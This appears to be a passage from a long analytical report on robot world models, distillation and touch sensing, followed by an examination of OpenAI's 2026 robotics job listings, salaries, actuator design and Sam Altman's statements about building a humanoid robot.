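That conversion requires no knowledge of mugs or coasters. *World Action Planner* could therefore train its controller in simulation on completely random movements. The video model shows what a successful push looks like, which it can learn from recordings of people. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) lets the user specify a task without words. Its video model receives the desired motion of an object, such as the mug's path to the coaster, and generates a robot interaction that produces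 it.

Generated clips can also serve as training data. *VeriTouch* (2026) describes DreamGen, a method that adapts a video model to a particular robot, generates clips of tasks and labels them with inferred actions. A policy then learns from these clips alongside real demonstrations. This could give a laboratory much more training data from the recordings it has, but a clip in which a mug slides before the gripper touches it would teach the policy something false. *VeriTouch* therefore screens its clips before extracting actions from them.

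### Making a slow model fast

Generating video takes too long for a robot that has to react. LingBot-VA, a model that generates video and actions together, uses 25 steps to remove noise from the video and 50 for the actions. According to *Flash-WAM* (2026), it takes 8.1 seconds to generate each batch of movements, so the robot couldn't respond in time if a mug started to tip.

Simply using fewer steps makes the robot much worse at its tasks, as *DriftWAM* (2026) notes. Distillation instead trains a fast model, the student, to imitate a slow one, the teacher. A simple version reduces the average of

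‖student(*ε*, *o*) − teacher(*ε*, *o*)‖²

where *ε* is the starting noise and *o* is what the robot senses. The teacher takes many steps to reach its result, and the student learns to reach nearly the same result in one.

*Flash-WAM* reports that a standard form of distillation cut LingBot-VA's success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 91.3% to 24.0%. The paper's own method distills video and actions in different ways. With one step for the video and two for the actions, the student succeeded 85.5% of the time and ran 19 times as fast as the teacher. On a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, the method succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 43.3% for a version that distilled only the video part.

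*GreenWAM* (2026) combined distillation with other optimizations. Ye and colleagues sped up their model, DreamZero, partly by reusing earlier calculations and storing numbers less precisely. The table gives the time each system needs for a batch of movements.

| Model | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | about 5.4 seconds | about 0.14 seconds | 38 times |
| LingBot-VA, with one step each for video and actions | 8.1 seconds | 0.35 seconds | 23 times |
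| GreenWAM | about 0.44 seconds | 0.035 seconds | 12 times |

The "before" figures for DreamZero and GreenWAM are calculated from their final speeds and speed-ups. The groups used different hardware, so the rows don't show which model is fastest. GreenWAM's time was measured on a powerful desktop graphics card, and its developers had not yet run the student on a robot's own computer.

A student model can also act without generating video. *W2A* (2026) transfers what a video model has learned into a model that outputs only actions, then removes the video model. In *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026), a compact policy learns its movements from human demonstrations while also learning from a world model's internal states. This extra training doesn't change the policy's speed. In the mug example, such a policy would look at the mug and push it without generating a clip first. As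 *W2A* acknowledges, the robot can then no longer imagine the future explicitly, so it can't compare several pushes in advance. If 宋 is right about OpenAI's plan, the plan resembled these methods most closely.

### The case for learning from video

Video is plentiful, and it shows how things move. Ye and colleagues argue that showing motion gives video models an advantage over vision-language-action models, which usually start from a model trained on still images and text. A vision-language-action model may recognise a shoelace and interpret the word "untie", but the robot will fail at the task if its training data contained no examples of untying.

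DreamZero supports the argument. Ye and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia built it from a 14-billion-parameter video model and trained it on about 500 hours of robot data. Real robots running DreamZero made more than twice as much progress on average on new tasks and in new surroundings as robots running leading vision-language-action models. Progress is a generous measure, though, because a robot can complete most of a task and still fail, as robots running Allshire and colleagues' policies often did when loading plates.

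DreamZero also benefited from video without recorded actions. Adding 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of video of another robot, improved its performance on unseen tasks by more than 42% in relative terms, so a score of 30% would rise to about 43%. Ye and colleagues also adapted the model to a different robot with 30 minutes of unstructured recordings. A similar result at OpenAI would have made its arm recordings more useful for a humanoid.

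The same researchers found that larger video models produced both better video predictions and better actions. This gives an advantage to a company with a strong video model and plenty of computing power, so it made sense for OpenAI to keep the Sora researchers after closing the app.

### Forces, touch and drifting predictions

Video reveals little about force, which matters most when the robot touches something. According to *Visuo-Tactile World Models*, vision-only models tend to make objects vanish, jump or deform unrealistically when a hand touches them. Adding fingertip sensors raised success by up to 35% on tasks such as pushing and wiping. The sensors made little difference to reaching through empty space, which suggests that contact is the main weakness of vision-only models.

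Touch data does not reliably solve the problem. *ContactWorld* (2026) compared ways of combining vision and touch on 12 tasks. Adding touch generally slowed the build-up of prediction errors but didn't always improve success, and the best combination succeeded only 36.1% of the time in simulation. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) added touch to three video-based models and tested them on two simulated tasks. The models plugged in an HDMI cable in 100%, 70% and 0% of trials, and all three failed at lifting a bottle. ACT, an imitation policy that generates no video, lifted it in 80%. The model that plugged in the cable every time also predicted touch readings best, but it still failed with the bottle, so good predictions did not guarantee a useful policy.

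*VTAM* (2026) reports more encouraging results: its video-based model learned to use touch without large-scale training on touch data and succeeded in 75% to 95% of trials on four real-robot tasks. This was comparable to models trained on more than 30,000 hours of robot data, most of it including touch. The result suggests that, at least for some tasks, developers can add the missing sense of touch with a modest amount of robot data.

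Predictions also drift, because when a model predicts a second frame from its own first frame, any mistake in the first carries over, much as a policy's small errors compound. DreamZero avoids this during operation by replacing its predicted frames with real camera images after each batch of movements. A planner predicting several seconds ahead can't do that, because it has no camera images of the future. *DreamDojo* (2026), a world model trained on human videos, reduces the problem by also training on its own predictions, which makes its training more like the way it is used.

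The planner must also recognise which pushes will fail. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested world models on 100 failed robot attempts and found that existing models predicted these less accurately than successful attempts, probably because they were trained mostly on successes. If a model wrongly predicts that a hard shove will leave the mug upright on the coaster, the planner may choose the shove. OpenAI had described the same weakness with the missed basketball shot.

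Better predictions of this kind seem to improve robots. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) trained policies using two world models, one of which followed the robot's commands more faithfully. Policies trained with the more faithful model succeeded 12 to 24 percentage points more often on four real tasks. With 25 trials per task, that is only three to six extra successes each, but the improvement appeared on all four tasks.

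Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, had a more basic objection in 2024. According to The Decoder, he considered predicting the world by generating pixels wasteful and doomed to fail, because detailed sensory input is too uncertain to predict. Later results support only his claim that it is wasteful. *W2A* and *VTAM* control robots without generating video. But both benefit from video prediction during training, and DreamZero performed well while generating video as the robot moved.

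OpenAI did not rely on video alone. Its listing for a field engineer said the robotics team depended on "high-quality real-world robot data". OpenAI also advertised for a Simulation Realism Engineer to close the gaps between simulation and reality, including in physics and sensors. A physics simulator calculates the contact forces that video lacks, so it could complement a world model. By November, OpenAI had come to prefer general-purpose models as the starting point for controlling robots.

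## Whom OpenAI recruited and what the job listings show

OpenAI has not published a list of its robotics staff, and outsiders can name only a few of its recruits. Its job listings give more information about the machines it wanted to build, though it is easy to read too much into them.

### The recruits known by name

The most senior recruit was Caitlin Kalinowski, who joined in November 2024 to lead robotics and consumer hardware. Her experience was in turning compact electronics into products rather than in robot learning. At Meta she had led development of Orion, a prototype pair of augmented-reality glasses, and she had earlier worked on virtual-reality headsets and Apple's laptops.

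Kalinowski resigned on 7 March 2026, about a week after OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US Department of Defense for classified work. In posts on X, she accepted that AI has a role in national security but said OpenAI had given too little thought to surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to lethal weapons that act without human authorization. Her main complaint was about governance, since OpenAI had announced the agreement before defining the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

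None of these reasons concerned the robots, and Kalinowski spoke warmly of the robotics team, so her departure is poor evidence that the project was in trouble. The county recorded OpenAI's lease on the Richmond warehouse two days after she resigned, and Altman's hiring post followed within three months.

Chengshu Li joined OpenAI from Stanford, Wired reported in September 2025. Li was first author on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities for simulated robots. Such a benchmark has to specify how the objects in each activity start out and how they must end up, so that a program can check whether the robot succeeded. That experience would help a laboratory that teaches robot arms household tasks measure whether its policies are improving.

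Another member of the team, Xingyu Lin, advertised a research job on X in March 2025. Lin's post, reproduced in LatestLY's *OpenAI Hiring* (2025), described a small team "building the robotics stack from zero to one" and studying "robot foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many robot tasks. By then OpenAI had been recording data for a month and advertising hardware jobs for two, so it was evidently hiring for the robot's hardware and its model at the same time.

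Aditya Ramesh, who led the team by the time of Altman's post, was already at OpenAI. Of the two leaders whose names are public, one came from consumer hardware and the other from image and video generation, while Li and Lin brought experience or interest in robot learning. This small sample includes none of the people who designed the actuators.

### How the advertisements changed in 2025

OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Robotics*, an early job listing that has since closed, described a team that "collaborates with partners across the robotics industry". Later listings omitted the mention of partners and described the team as "focused on unlocking general-purpose robotics".

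The hardware jobs that Kalinowski announced in January 2025 made the change clear. The Decoder suggested at the time that OpenAI might have decided that software alone wouldn't produce AGI, found a way around its earlier shortage of data, or seen a business opportunity. The job listings fit all three explanations, so they reveal little about OpenAI's motive.

One of OpenAI's early hardware job listings, *Mechanical Architect, Robotics*, was for someone to help evaluate and refine new physical configurations. An engineer who only maintained purchased robot arms would not need to do that, so OpenAI was at least considering different bodies for its robots.

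Wired's September 2025 report also described jobs requiring expertise in teleoperation and simulation, and one for a mechanical engineer to work on touch and motion sensors. Eleven months later, OpenAI (2026) was again looking for a mechanical engineer to develop "novel tactile, proprioceptive and force sensor solutions". (Proprioceptive sensors measure the robot's own position and movement.) OpenAI was still interested in touch sensing, whether it had failed to fill the first job or wanted a second engineer.

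By November 2025 OpenAI was also looking for a recruiter to work only on robotics, running searches across engineering, hardware and operations. It told applicants that the team worked "like a startup inside OpenAI". OpenAI had therefore been preparing its recruiting drive for at least half a year when the press noticed it in mid-2026.

### How many jobs were open

Reported counts of OpenAI's open robotics jobs in 2026 range from 11 to 27. Much of the variation comes from real changes in the number of openings, but the counting methods also differed.

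| Date in 2026 | Jobs | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| May | 11 | Robotics jobs in San Francisco |
| 1 June | 19 | Unclear |
| 14 August | 23 | Results of a search on OpenAI's careers page |
| 19 September | 27 | Results of a search for "robotics" on the same page |
| 21 October | 27 | A headline figure, probably the September one |
| 28 October | 15 | Jobs that OpenAI assigned to its Robotics team |
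| November | 15 | The number that the OpenAI engineer David Schnurr gave |

The May figure of 11 comes from the news site Startup Fortune, as cited in humanoid.guide's *OpenAI robotics hiring expands, raising stakes for humanoids*. The titles included an actuator designer, a simulation engineer, a 3D-printing technician and a manager for data collection. *Salariu de 500.000 dolari pe an pentru un inginer* (Tătaru, 2026) gives the same figure, citing Business Insider. The 19 reported for 1 June is harder to explain. Either OpenAI added about eight jobs around the time of Altman's post, or the later count used broader criteria.

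The September count of 27 jobs comes from *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (小波, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, which searched OpenAI's careers page for "robotics" and went through the results job by job. Such a search also finds jobs in other departments, and the 27 included a lawyer for robotics contracts and a manager for environment, health and safety.

The number of robotics jobs on OpenAI's complete list of 28 October depends on how they are counted. Of the 801 jobs listed, 15 belong to the Robotics team. Counting titles that contain the word "robotics" gives ten. That count misses the team's jobs titled "Field Engineer" and "Manufacturing Engineer, Motors & Actuators", but includes a health and safety manager on the Workplace team. A search of the full text would presumably find at least 16.

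Still, most of the fall from 27 to 15 was probably real. At least eight of the jobs that 小波 described in September had gone by 28 October:

- the three actuator design jobs (general, electromagnetic and gears)
- the firmware engineer
- the programme manager for sensors
- two managers for data collection
- the supply-chain manager

OpenAI's robotics job listings dwindled while the total on its careers page grew from 734 on 14 August to 801.

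Schnurr gave the number 15 after Fortune reported the end of the separate team, but the list had already shrunk to 15 more than two weeks before the report. The drop therefore does not show that the reorganisation eliminated the twelve missing jobs. OpenAI may have filled them or may already have been changing its plans, and the list is equally consistent with both.

### What the jobs paid

According to Tătaru, advertised base salaries in September ranged from $177,000 to $500,000 a year, plus company shares. The highest figure was for a machine-learning engineer who would build systems to process robot training data and move it between many computers. OpenAI's own advertisements and copies of them on job boards give the salary ranges for the other jobs.

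| Job | Advertised base pay |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer, distributed data systems | $500,000 |
| Actuator design engineer | $342,000 to $445,000 |
| Mechanical engineer, touch and force sensors | $266,000 to $310,000 |
| Field engineer | $225,000 to $318,000 |
| Electrical engineer | $210,000 to $310,000 |

The lowest salary listed in OpenAI's *Actuator Design Engineer* (2026) is higher than the highest salary for the electrical, sensor or field engineer. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI considered good actuator designers scarce and important. Another is that it placed the job in its Research department, which may have a higher pay scale.

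Press summaries tend to obscure differences in pay between the jobs. BestHub's *OpenAI Revives Robotics* gives a range of $210,000 to $310,000 for four jobs, including the actuator designer. OpenAI's *Electrical Engineer, Robotics* lists the same range, so BestHub seems to have applied one job's pay to all four.

The half-million-dollar salary made headlines, but OpenAI had already advertised a robotics job, *Research Engineer, Robotics*, that paid up to $530,000. By 2026, OpenAI had become willing to pay a hardware engineer nearly as much as a machine-learning specialist.

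### The jobs of 2026 by type of work

The table sorts the jobs OpenAI advertised in 2026. The last column shows how many were still open on the Robotics team on 28 October. A fifteenth job, programme manager for "Robotics Infrastructure", could fit in several rows.

| Type of work | Jobs advertised | Open on 28 October |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators and gears | Designers for actuators, gears, motors and their electromagnetic parts; test-stand engineer; technician; programme manager | 4 |
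| Sensing, electronics and firmware | Touch-sensor, electrical, computing, circuit-board and firmware engineers; programme manager for sensors | 3 |
| Motion control | Control systems software engineer | 1 |
| Simulation | Simulation applications engineer; simulation realism engineer | 0 |
| Data collection | Station engineer; field engineer; robotics software engineer; operations and programme managers | 2 |
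| Training infrastructure | Machine-learning engineer for distributed data; software engineer for training systems | 0 |
| Manufacturing and supply chain | Manufacturing engineer; two circuit-board test engineers; prototyping technicians; supply-chain manager | 3 |
| Safety and legal | Lead safety engineer; health and safety manager (Workplace team); commercial lawyer | 1 |

By late October, the Robotics team listed 15 jobs. Ten concerned motors, actuators or electronics, and none was for a researcher or an engineer who trains models, so the list alone made the team look like a hardware department.

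### Why a robot company designs its own actuators

小波 gives the most detail on the actuator jobs. OpenAI wanted "custom robotic actuators", and the designer would have to balance strength against weight, heat, cost, reliability and how easily an outside force can push the joint backwards. The last of these, called backdrivability, conflicts directly with strength. With a gear that turns the motor *N* times for each turn of the joint, and ignoring friction,

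joint torque = *N* × motor torque

felt inertia = *N*² × rotor inertia

where inertia is resistance to a change of speed. The felt inertia is what somebody would notice on pushing the arm by hand. Suppose a motor produces 1 newton-metre and its spinning part has an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m². These numbers are invented but reasonable.

| Gear ratio *N* | Joint torque | Felt inertia | Equivalent weight held half a metre from the joint |
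|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 N·m | 0.01 kg·m² | 40 g |
| 50 | 50 N·m | 0.25 kg·m² | 1 kg |
| 100 | 100 N·m | 1 kg·m² | 4 kg |

Raising the gear ratio from 10 to 100 makes the joint ten times as strong, but it also makes the motor resist a push a hundred times as much. If the arm bumps into a table, it hits as though it were carrying another four kilograms. A low ratio makes the arm gentler but requires a stronger motor, which is normally bigger and heavier. This helps explain why OpenAI looked for an electromagnetic designer and a gear designer as well as someone to design the whole unit.

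Gears also have a little play between their teeth. With 0.1° of play at the shoulder, a hand 70 cm away can move about 1.2 mm before the motor has any effect on it. That is enough for the hand to miss the edge of a towel, and a policy trained on one arm may learn to compensate for play that the next arm doesn't have. 小波 argues that OpenAI wanted to design the robot's body to correct such faults in the hardware.

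OpenAI also planned its own test stands, called dynamometers, in which a second motor resists the actuator while instruments measure torque, speed and temperature. The basic calculation is

efficiency = (torque × speed) / (voltage × current)

An actuator that delivers 20 newton-metres at 5 radians a second produces 100 watts. If it draws 3 amps at 48 volts, it consumes 144 watts, so its efficiency is 69% and the other 44 watts heat the joint. Engineers can use such measurements to work out how long a robot can work before it overheats. The measurements would also make a simulator of the robot more accurate.

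OpenAI could be hiring for these jobs without planning to build a humanoid. A company that runs robot arms around the clock to collect data might want actuators that last longer or cost less, and the leader arms that operators move by hand need joints with very little resistance. A test stand is also useful for comparing suppliers' actuators. These needs can explain some of the jobs but don't easily explain the whole group, because a company that mainly wanted to buy actuators would have little use for separate specialists in gear teeth and electromagnetic design.

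### Sensors, firmware and control

The programme manager for sensors would deal with cameras, microphones, motion sensors, proximity sensors, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The list suggests robots that move around, because an arm fixed to a table has little need for radar or lidar. This isn't conclusive, since factories also use laser scanners to stop a fixed robot when a person comes too close.

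小波 reports that OpenAI asked for experience with watchdogs, redundancy and safe states in firmware, the software built into the robot's electronics. A watchdog is a timer that the main program has to reset every few milliseconds. If the program crashes, the timer runs out and the firmware puts the robot into a safe state. For a wheeled robot, that can mean stopping the motors. A standing humanoid would fall over if its motors stopped, so its firmware has to take another step, such as lowering the body first.

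The control engineer works one level higher. In its listing for a *Control Systems Software Engineer, Robotics*, OpenAI called this a "foundational role" and sought someone to "architect, implement, tune, and verify" the control software. Adapting a bought robot would involve tuning and verifying, but much less architecture. The word "foundational" might suggest that OpenAI had barely started on control, but job listings often stay up after circumstances have changed.

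小波 infers from these jobs that OpenAI planned a layered system, with a large model to interpret the task and fast programs to run the motors. That is very likely right but not very revealing, since practically every modern robot has such layers. The listings don't show how much the large model would do, which was the open question.

### Simulation, data and training

OpenAI had simulation jobs open in the spring, but the robotics team's list had none in October. OpenAI may have wanted the engineers to train policies in simulation, as its first robotics team did, to test policies before physical trials, or to try out designs for new hardware. The disappearance of the jobs doesn't show that OpenAI gave up on simulation, since it may have filled them.

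The data-collection jobs had a clearer purpose, which was to run and expand the laboratory in San Francisco. According to 小波, OpenAI wanted a programme manager to turn robots, sensors and operators' controls into a "production-ready" system and extend it to several sites. This is consistent with the plans for a second laboratory in Richmond. OpenAI also offered up to $318,000 for a field engineer to keep the stations running. That is a high salary for work that is largely maintenance, and it suggests that OpenAI considered idle stations very expensive.

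These jobs are also the best alternative explanation for many of the others. A building full of robot arms needs electrical engineers, technicians, circuit boards, spare parts and software, even if the company never sells a robot. OpenAI's robotics software engineer, for instance, was to work on data collection and evaluation, not on a product.

The training jobs involved handling large quantities of data. JustJobs lists one in "ML Systems & Training Architecture" on the robotics team, in addition to the highest-paid job. OpenAI would not have needed such people for a few hundred hours of recordings. But the data could have been either video for world models or recordings from robots, so these jobs don't indicate how much the laboratory had collected.

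### From prototype to product

The supply-chain job is the strongest evidence that OpenAI planned more than research. In the advertisement, as quoted by 小波, OpenAI calls itself "a growing hardware company". The manager would first find suppliers for prototypes, then prepare for a product launch and finally for high-volume manufacturing. The parts included gears, precision-machined metal and finished circuit boards. The manager would also help recruit buyers and someone to deal with contract manufacturers.

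OpenAI was also developing its own computer chips and consumer devices, and the list of 28 October includes many hardware jobs for both, so the description "a growing hardware company" would have been accurate even without a robot. The advertisement set out a sequence of stages but gave no dates. OpenAI was planning for mass production, but that is a much earlier stage than having a design ready for it.

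The jobs still open in October included one for an engineer in motor and actuator manufacturing and two for engineers to test circuit boards. The three actuator design jobs were no longer listed. OpenAI may have hired its designers and moved on to building and testing, but it had also advertised for test-stand engineers in September, so the order of the listings may not be significant. OpenAI's listing for a *Prototyping Lab Technician, Robotics* describes earlier-stage work, building prototypes and running experiments.

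In its listing for a *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics*, OpenAI sought someone to "define and lead the product safety strategy for our robotics program". Product safety concerns customers, regulators and liability, and a company has no reason to plan for it unless it expects its robots to be used outside its own buildings. The health and safety manager would have handled the safety of laboratory staff working beside moving arms. The lawyer's duties included the "commercialization of next-generation robotics systems", along with ordinary supplier contracts, which a research laboratory also signs.

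Ticong reported that Altman also said in his hiring post that OpenAI was seeking engineers to "program and manufacture robots that are useful for society". The supply-chain and safety jobs show that OpenAI was serious about manufacturing.

### The limits of job listings as evidence

OpenAI advertised 27 job openings, though TMTPost's headline, *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*, translates as a claim that it has recruited 27 employees to build the body. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the 27 jobs it filled. It may have hired nobody for some and several people for others, because a company can hire more than one person through a single listing.

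Some of OpenAI's job advertisements stay up for years. *OpenAI hiring trends*, by FirstIn, a small site that tracks job boards, found one that had been open for 3.2 years in August 2026. An advertisement for alignment researchers was two years old at the time and still up in October. FirstIn takes such cases as a sign that the standard is high, the pay is wrong or candidates keep refusing. For a job like alignment researcher, continuous hiring seems at least as likely. FirstIn also counts filled and withdrawn jobs together, because an outsider can't tell them apart.

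The robotics jobs have the same problem, since a job that has been open for nine months or more is weak evidence of what a team needed in its last few weeks. One job board already marked the advertisement for an electrical engineer as more than six months old in June 2026, and OpenAI still had a job with that title in late October. refresh.cv's *OpenAI open jobs* dates the robotics software engineer job 26 January 2026. It gives the same date for the other jobs around it, so that is probably when the site copied the page, and the advertisement may be older.

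OpenAI also reused wording across its job advertisements. Those for the control, safety, software, prototyping and touch-sensor jobs all begin with the same description of the team, including its interest in "a broad range of robotic form factors". Five advertisements with that phrase are therefore no better evidence of this interest than one, and the sentences about each particular job are more informative. OpenAI also calls the mechanical architect a hardware engineer in that job's advertisement, presumably because somebody adapted an older text.

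Job titles can also mislead. On the robotics team, "data acquisition" meant recording robots, but JustJobs shows that OpenAI also had a Data Acquisition team that ran its web crawlers, so a count of that phrase would mix the two. Job boards also misclassify jobs. One put the mechanical architect under IT, and refresh.cv labels the robotics software engineer "Frontend", which normally means designing web pages.

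### Which conclusions survive

The safest conclusion is that OpenAI intended to design its own actuators. It advertised several specialised jobs with different duties, offered a pay range well above that of other hardware engineers, and sought a programme manager to coordinate the work. Old or copied advertisements could not produce that combination by accident. It is equally safe to conclude that OpenAI planned to collect robot data on a large scale, because the laboratory existed and outsiders had described it.

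OpenAI was likely preparing to sell or deploy robots. The jobs in supply chain, product safety and commercial law all suggest this, and the data laboratory can't explain all their duties. The listings do not show that OpenAI had a finished design, a factory or a launch date.

The job listings are weak evidence that OpenAI is developing a humanoid, so the case for one depends on what Altman said. The gears, touch sensors and radar in them would suit a wheeled robot with two arms just as well, and OpenAI left the design open by referring to many "form factors".

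The size of the team remains unknown, and the number of job openings does not measure it. The increase from 11 openings to 27 shows only that OpenAI wanted to grow quickly between May and September. The later fall to 15 does not show that the company was retreating from robotics.

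## What Altman said about a humanoid

Reports of OpenAI's supposed humanoid announcement in October 2026 cite the company's job listings and two interviews that Altman gave in September. OpenAI itself does not appear to have published anything about a humanoid in October.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What Altman added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 September | Episode of the Sources podcast | OpenAI will build a humanoid and other kinds of robot |
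| 12 September | Fortune publishes an interview from the day before | He expects a demonstration in 2027 |
| 17 October | Engadget combines the two interviews with the job listings | Nothing |
| 18 to 20 October | Other outlets repeat the story | Nothing |
| 29 October | Episode of the Cheeky Pint podcast | OpenAI will direct its robots at data centres |

The date of the podcast is uncertain. Sources' *Trailer* announced the episode for Tuesday 1 September, but The Paper's *山姆·奥特曼首次明确表态* (2026) dates the remark to 2 September. Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software* cites an interview by Alex Heath in TIME, dated 26 August. Heath is the journalist behind Sources, so both versions may come from one conversation.

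### The two September interviews

When the podcast interviewer asked whether OpenAI was developing humanoids or machines for data centres, Altman answered "Both" and added, "We will definitely do a humanoid," according to humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*. He said OpenAI would build robots in other forms as well.

Altman explained the human form by saying that "the world is very much designed for people", according to bdnews24's *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026). He gave no details of the design, which he considered "less important than really figuring out the brain that makes the robot work", meaning the AI that controls it.

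Altman expected robots to work in industry before they entered homes, in line with the aims he had set out in June. According to *奥尔特曼：OpenAI肯定会研发人形机器人* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he wanted them to build and maintain data centres. He also thought everyone would eventually own a robot, and said he would like one to do the things he didn't want to do.

In the same report, Altman said that not every robot had to be a humanoid, and gave a robot for data centres as an example of a different form. Most later coverage left this out. He was therefore already considering another shape for the work he expected robots to do first. The humanoid fits his long-term aim of a personal robot better.

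The Fortune interview was mainly about the dangers of AI and OpenAI's plans to sell shares. The article that accompanies the video, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), doesn't mention robots. Later reports quote Altman as telling Fortune, "I think we'll have a cool demo in 2027", and adding that robots would not be common on the streets for several more years. The Russian site iXBT published the story on 13 September, five weeks before the supposed announcement, under the headline *«Мы покажем что-то впечатляющее»* (2026) ("We will show something impressive").

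Altman doesn't mention a humanoid in the quoted sentence about the demo. He may well have meant one, but his words could also describe a robot arm doing housework.

### How old remarks became October's news

Parvez published the Engadget article on 17 October. Tags in the page's code list its intent as "Evergreen" and the source of the idea as "Competitor Analysis", which suggests that no new statement from OpenAI prompted it. IT之家 ran a similar article, *OpenAI将研发人形机器人，奥尔特曼称核心是打造“大脑”* (2026), the next morning, and Gulf Times ran an agency report, *OpenAI confirms plans to build humanoid robot* (2026), on 19 October. A day later bdnews24, relying on India Today, called the remarks an "announcement".

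The claims also became firmer as outlets repeated them. IT之家's October article called the "cool demo" a 演示样机, a demonstration prototype. On 20 October, גינזבורג (2026) reported in *ChatGPT מקבל גוף* that OpenAI was preparing to present a first prototype. Ubergizmo's headline, *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026), presented Altman's expectation as a company announcement with a date. These versions lead readers to expect a particular new machine, although OpenAI could give a demo with a robot arm it had bought.

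Altman talked about robots again in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an interview by John Collison dated 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported that Altman told the podcast OpenAI would focus its robotics programme on data centres, and that he thought self-replicating data centres were "within grasp". He presumably meant that robots would help build the next data centre, a plan that doesn't depend on their having a human shape.

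### What he left out

Altman named no manufacturing partner, price or sale date. Citing Forbes, humanoid.guide adds that OpenAI had disclosed no prototype, delivery schedule or production target. OpenAI also had not said publicly who would assemble the humanoid or what its first job would be. Gulf Times says the final design, the technical specifications and the abilities OpenAI would demonstrate are also unknown.

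A price and an order page would not have proved much either, since 1X had both for its NEO but had delivered none to customers by late August. According to Forbes, Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid about five years after announcing it, missed a target of roughly 10,000 robots in 2025 and had not shipped any to customers. If OpenAI took equally long, it would start production in about 2031, which is consistent with Altman's "several more years".

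Elon Musk considers Optimus the hardest of Tesla's products to manufacture in large numbers, partly because its supply chain is largely new. His view is compatible with Altman's claim that the brain matters more than the body. The policy is likely to be the main obstacle to a demonstration, since OpenAI needs only one working robot and engineers can stand by to repair it. But OpenAI would need thousands of durable bodies to sell robots.

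### Does the robot need a human shape?

People have built doors, tools and workplaces to fit their bodies. A robot with the same shape could use them as they are, and one design could do many jobs.

This is a better argument for arms and hands than for legs. To open a door, type or use a drill, a robot needs a hand at the right height, which two arms on a wheeled base can provide. Legs help with stairs, ladders and rough ground. Wheels would suit maintenance in a finished data centre, where the floors are level so that staff can roll heavy server racks across them. Legs would be more useful on a construction site and in many homes.

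Legs have a price in stability. The simplest model of a standing robot is a stiff pole balanced on its end. If the robot does nothing to correct a small lean, the lean grows as

lean after *t* seconds = starting lean × cosh(*t* × √(*g*/*h*))

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, *h* is the height of the robot's centre of mass, and cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. With *h* at 1 metre, a lean of 1° becomes 2.5° after half a second and 11.5° after a second. Now take a wheeled robot with its centre of mass 60 cm above the floor and its wheels 30 cm to either side. It stays upright with its power off until something tilts it by about 27°, so a control program that freezes for a few seconds would merely stop it.

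Legs also need actuators, while a wheeled base needs only a few motors. Actuators make up 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to humanoid.guide, which cites Forbes and the consultancy McKinsey. If a robot has 30 equally priced actuators that together make up half the parts cost, and 12 of them are in the legs, the leg actuators account for 12/30 × 50%, or 20%, of the parts cost. The true share may be higher because the leg actuators have to carry the whole robot.

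For a single repeated job, a specialized machine usually works better than either design. A dishwasher cleans plates better than any robot washing them by hand, but it can't clear the table. The choice therefore depends on how many different jobs a robot would do in one place. So far, Ambi's parcel sorters, which do only one job, have a stronger record in paid work than Figure's humanoids at BMW. Fortune (2025) reported in late December that non-humanoid robots worked with a speed and precision that were difficult for humanoids, and even people, to match.

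Koetsier reports that worldwide shipments of humanoids rose by 272% in the first half of 2026. Fortune reported from a humanoid conference in December 2025 that McKinsey had counted about 50 companies that had each raised at least $100 million to develop humanoids. But shipment figures don't measure how much useful work the robots do, and some of the buyers may be other developers. At that conference, a Stanford researcher who had just incorporated a start-up said that "the first customers are really the people here". Fortune also quoted the view that a lot of research "still needs to be solved".

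Investors have disagreed about the timing for years. In 2024 an investor named Rockley, who was backing other kinds of robot and so had a stake in the answer, told Fortune that humanoids would take "decades upon decades" to succeed commercially. The growth in shipments suggests that forecast was too pessimistic about production, but it doesn't show when humanoids will be commercially successful.

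Another reason for OpenAI to build a robot is to collect training data. A company that runs its own robots can record what each one attempted, how hard it gripped and what moved as a result. However, a wheeled robot with the same arms and hands would record nearly all of this too. A human shape might make it easier to learn from videos of people, since the robot's arms and hands would resemble those on screen, but the legs would again add little for folding towels.

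On this evidence, arms on wheels are the better choice for data centres over the next few years. The humanoid makes more sense as a long-term bet on one robot for homes and varied workplaces, if legs become cheap and reliable. OpenAI doesn't have to choose yet, and Altman said it would make both.

### What a demonstration in 2027 could show

A demonstration can prove that a robot is able to do a task. Most existing demonstrations show movement. XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, had its IRON humanoid walk off the production line, and Unitree's robots have broken sprinting records. Neither is evidence that the robot can load a dishwasher. If OpenAI showed a humanoid tidying a kitchen it had never seen, with objects the audience had brought, that would be strong evidence of general ability.

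Reliability is much harder to demonstrate. If a robot succeeds *n* times in a row without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Successes in a row | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single flawless performance thus doesn't rule out that the robot nearly always fails. The table also assumes that the company shows every attempt. If a robot succeeds 20% of the time, as OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand did on the hardest scrambles, a team that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of recording at least one success.

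Short demonstrations also don't show how failures accumulate over a long job. If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 100-step job only 37% of the time.

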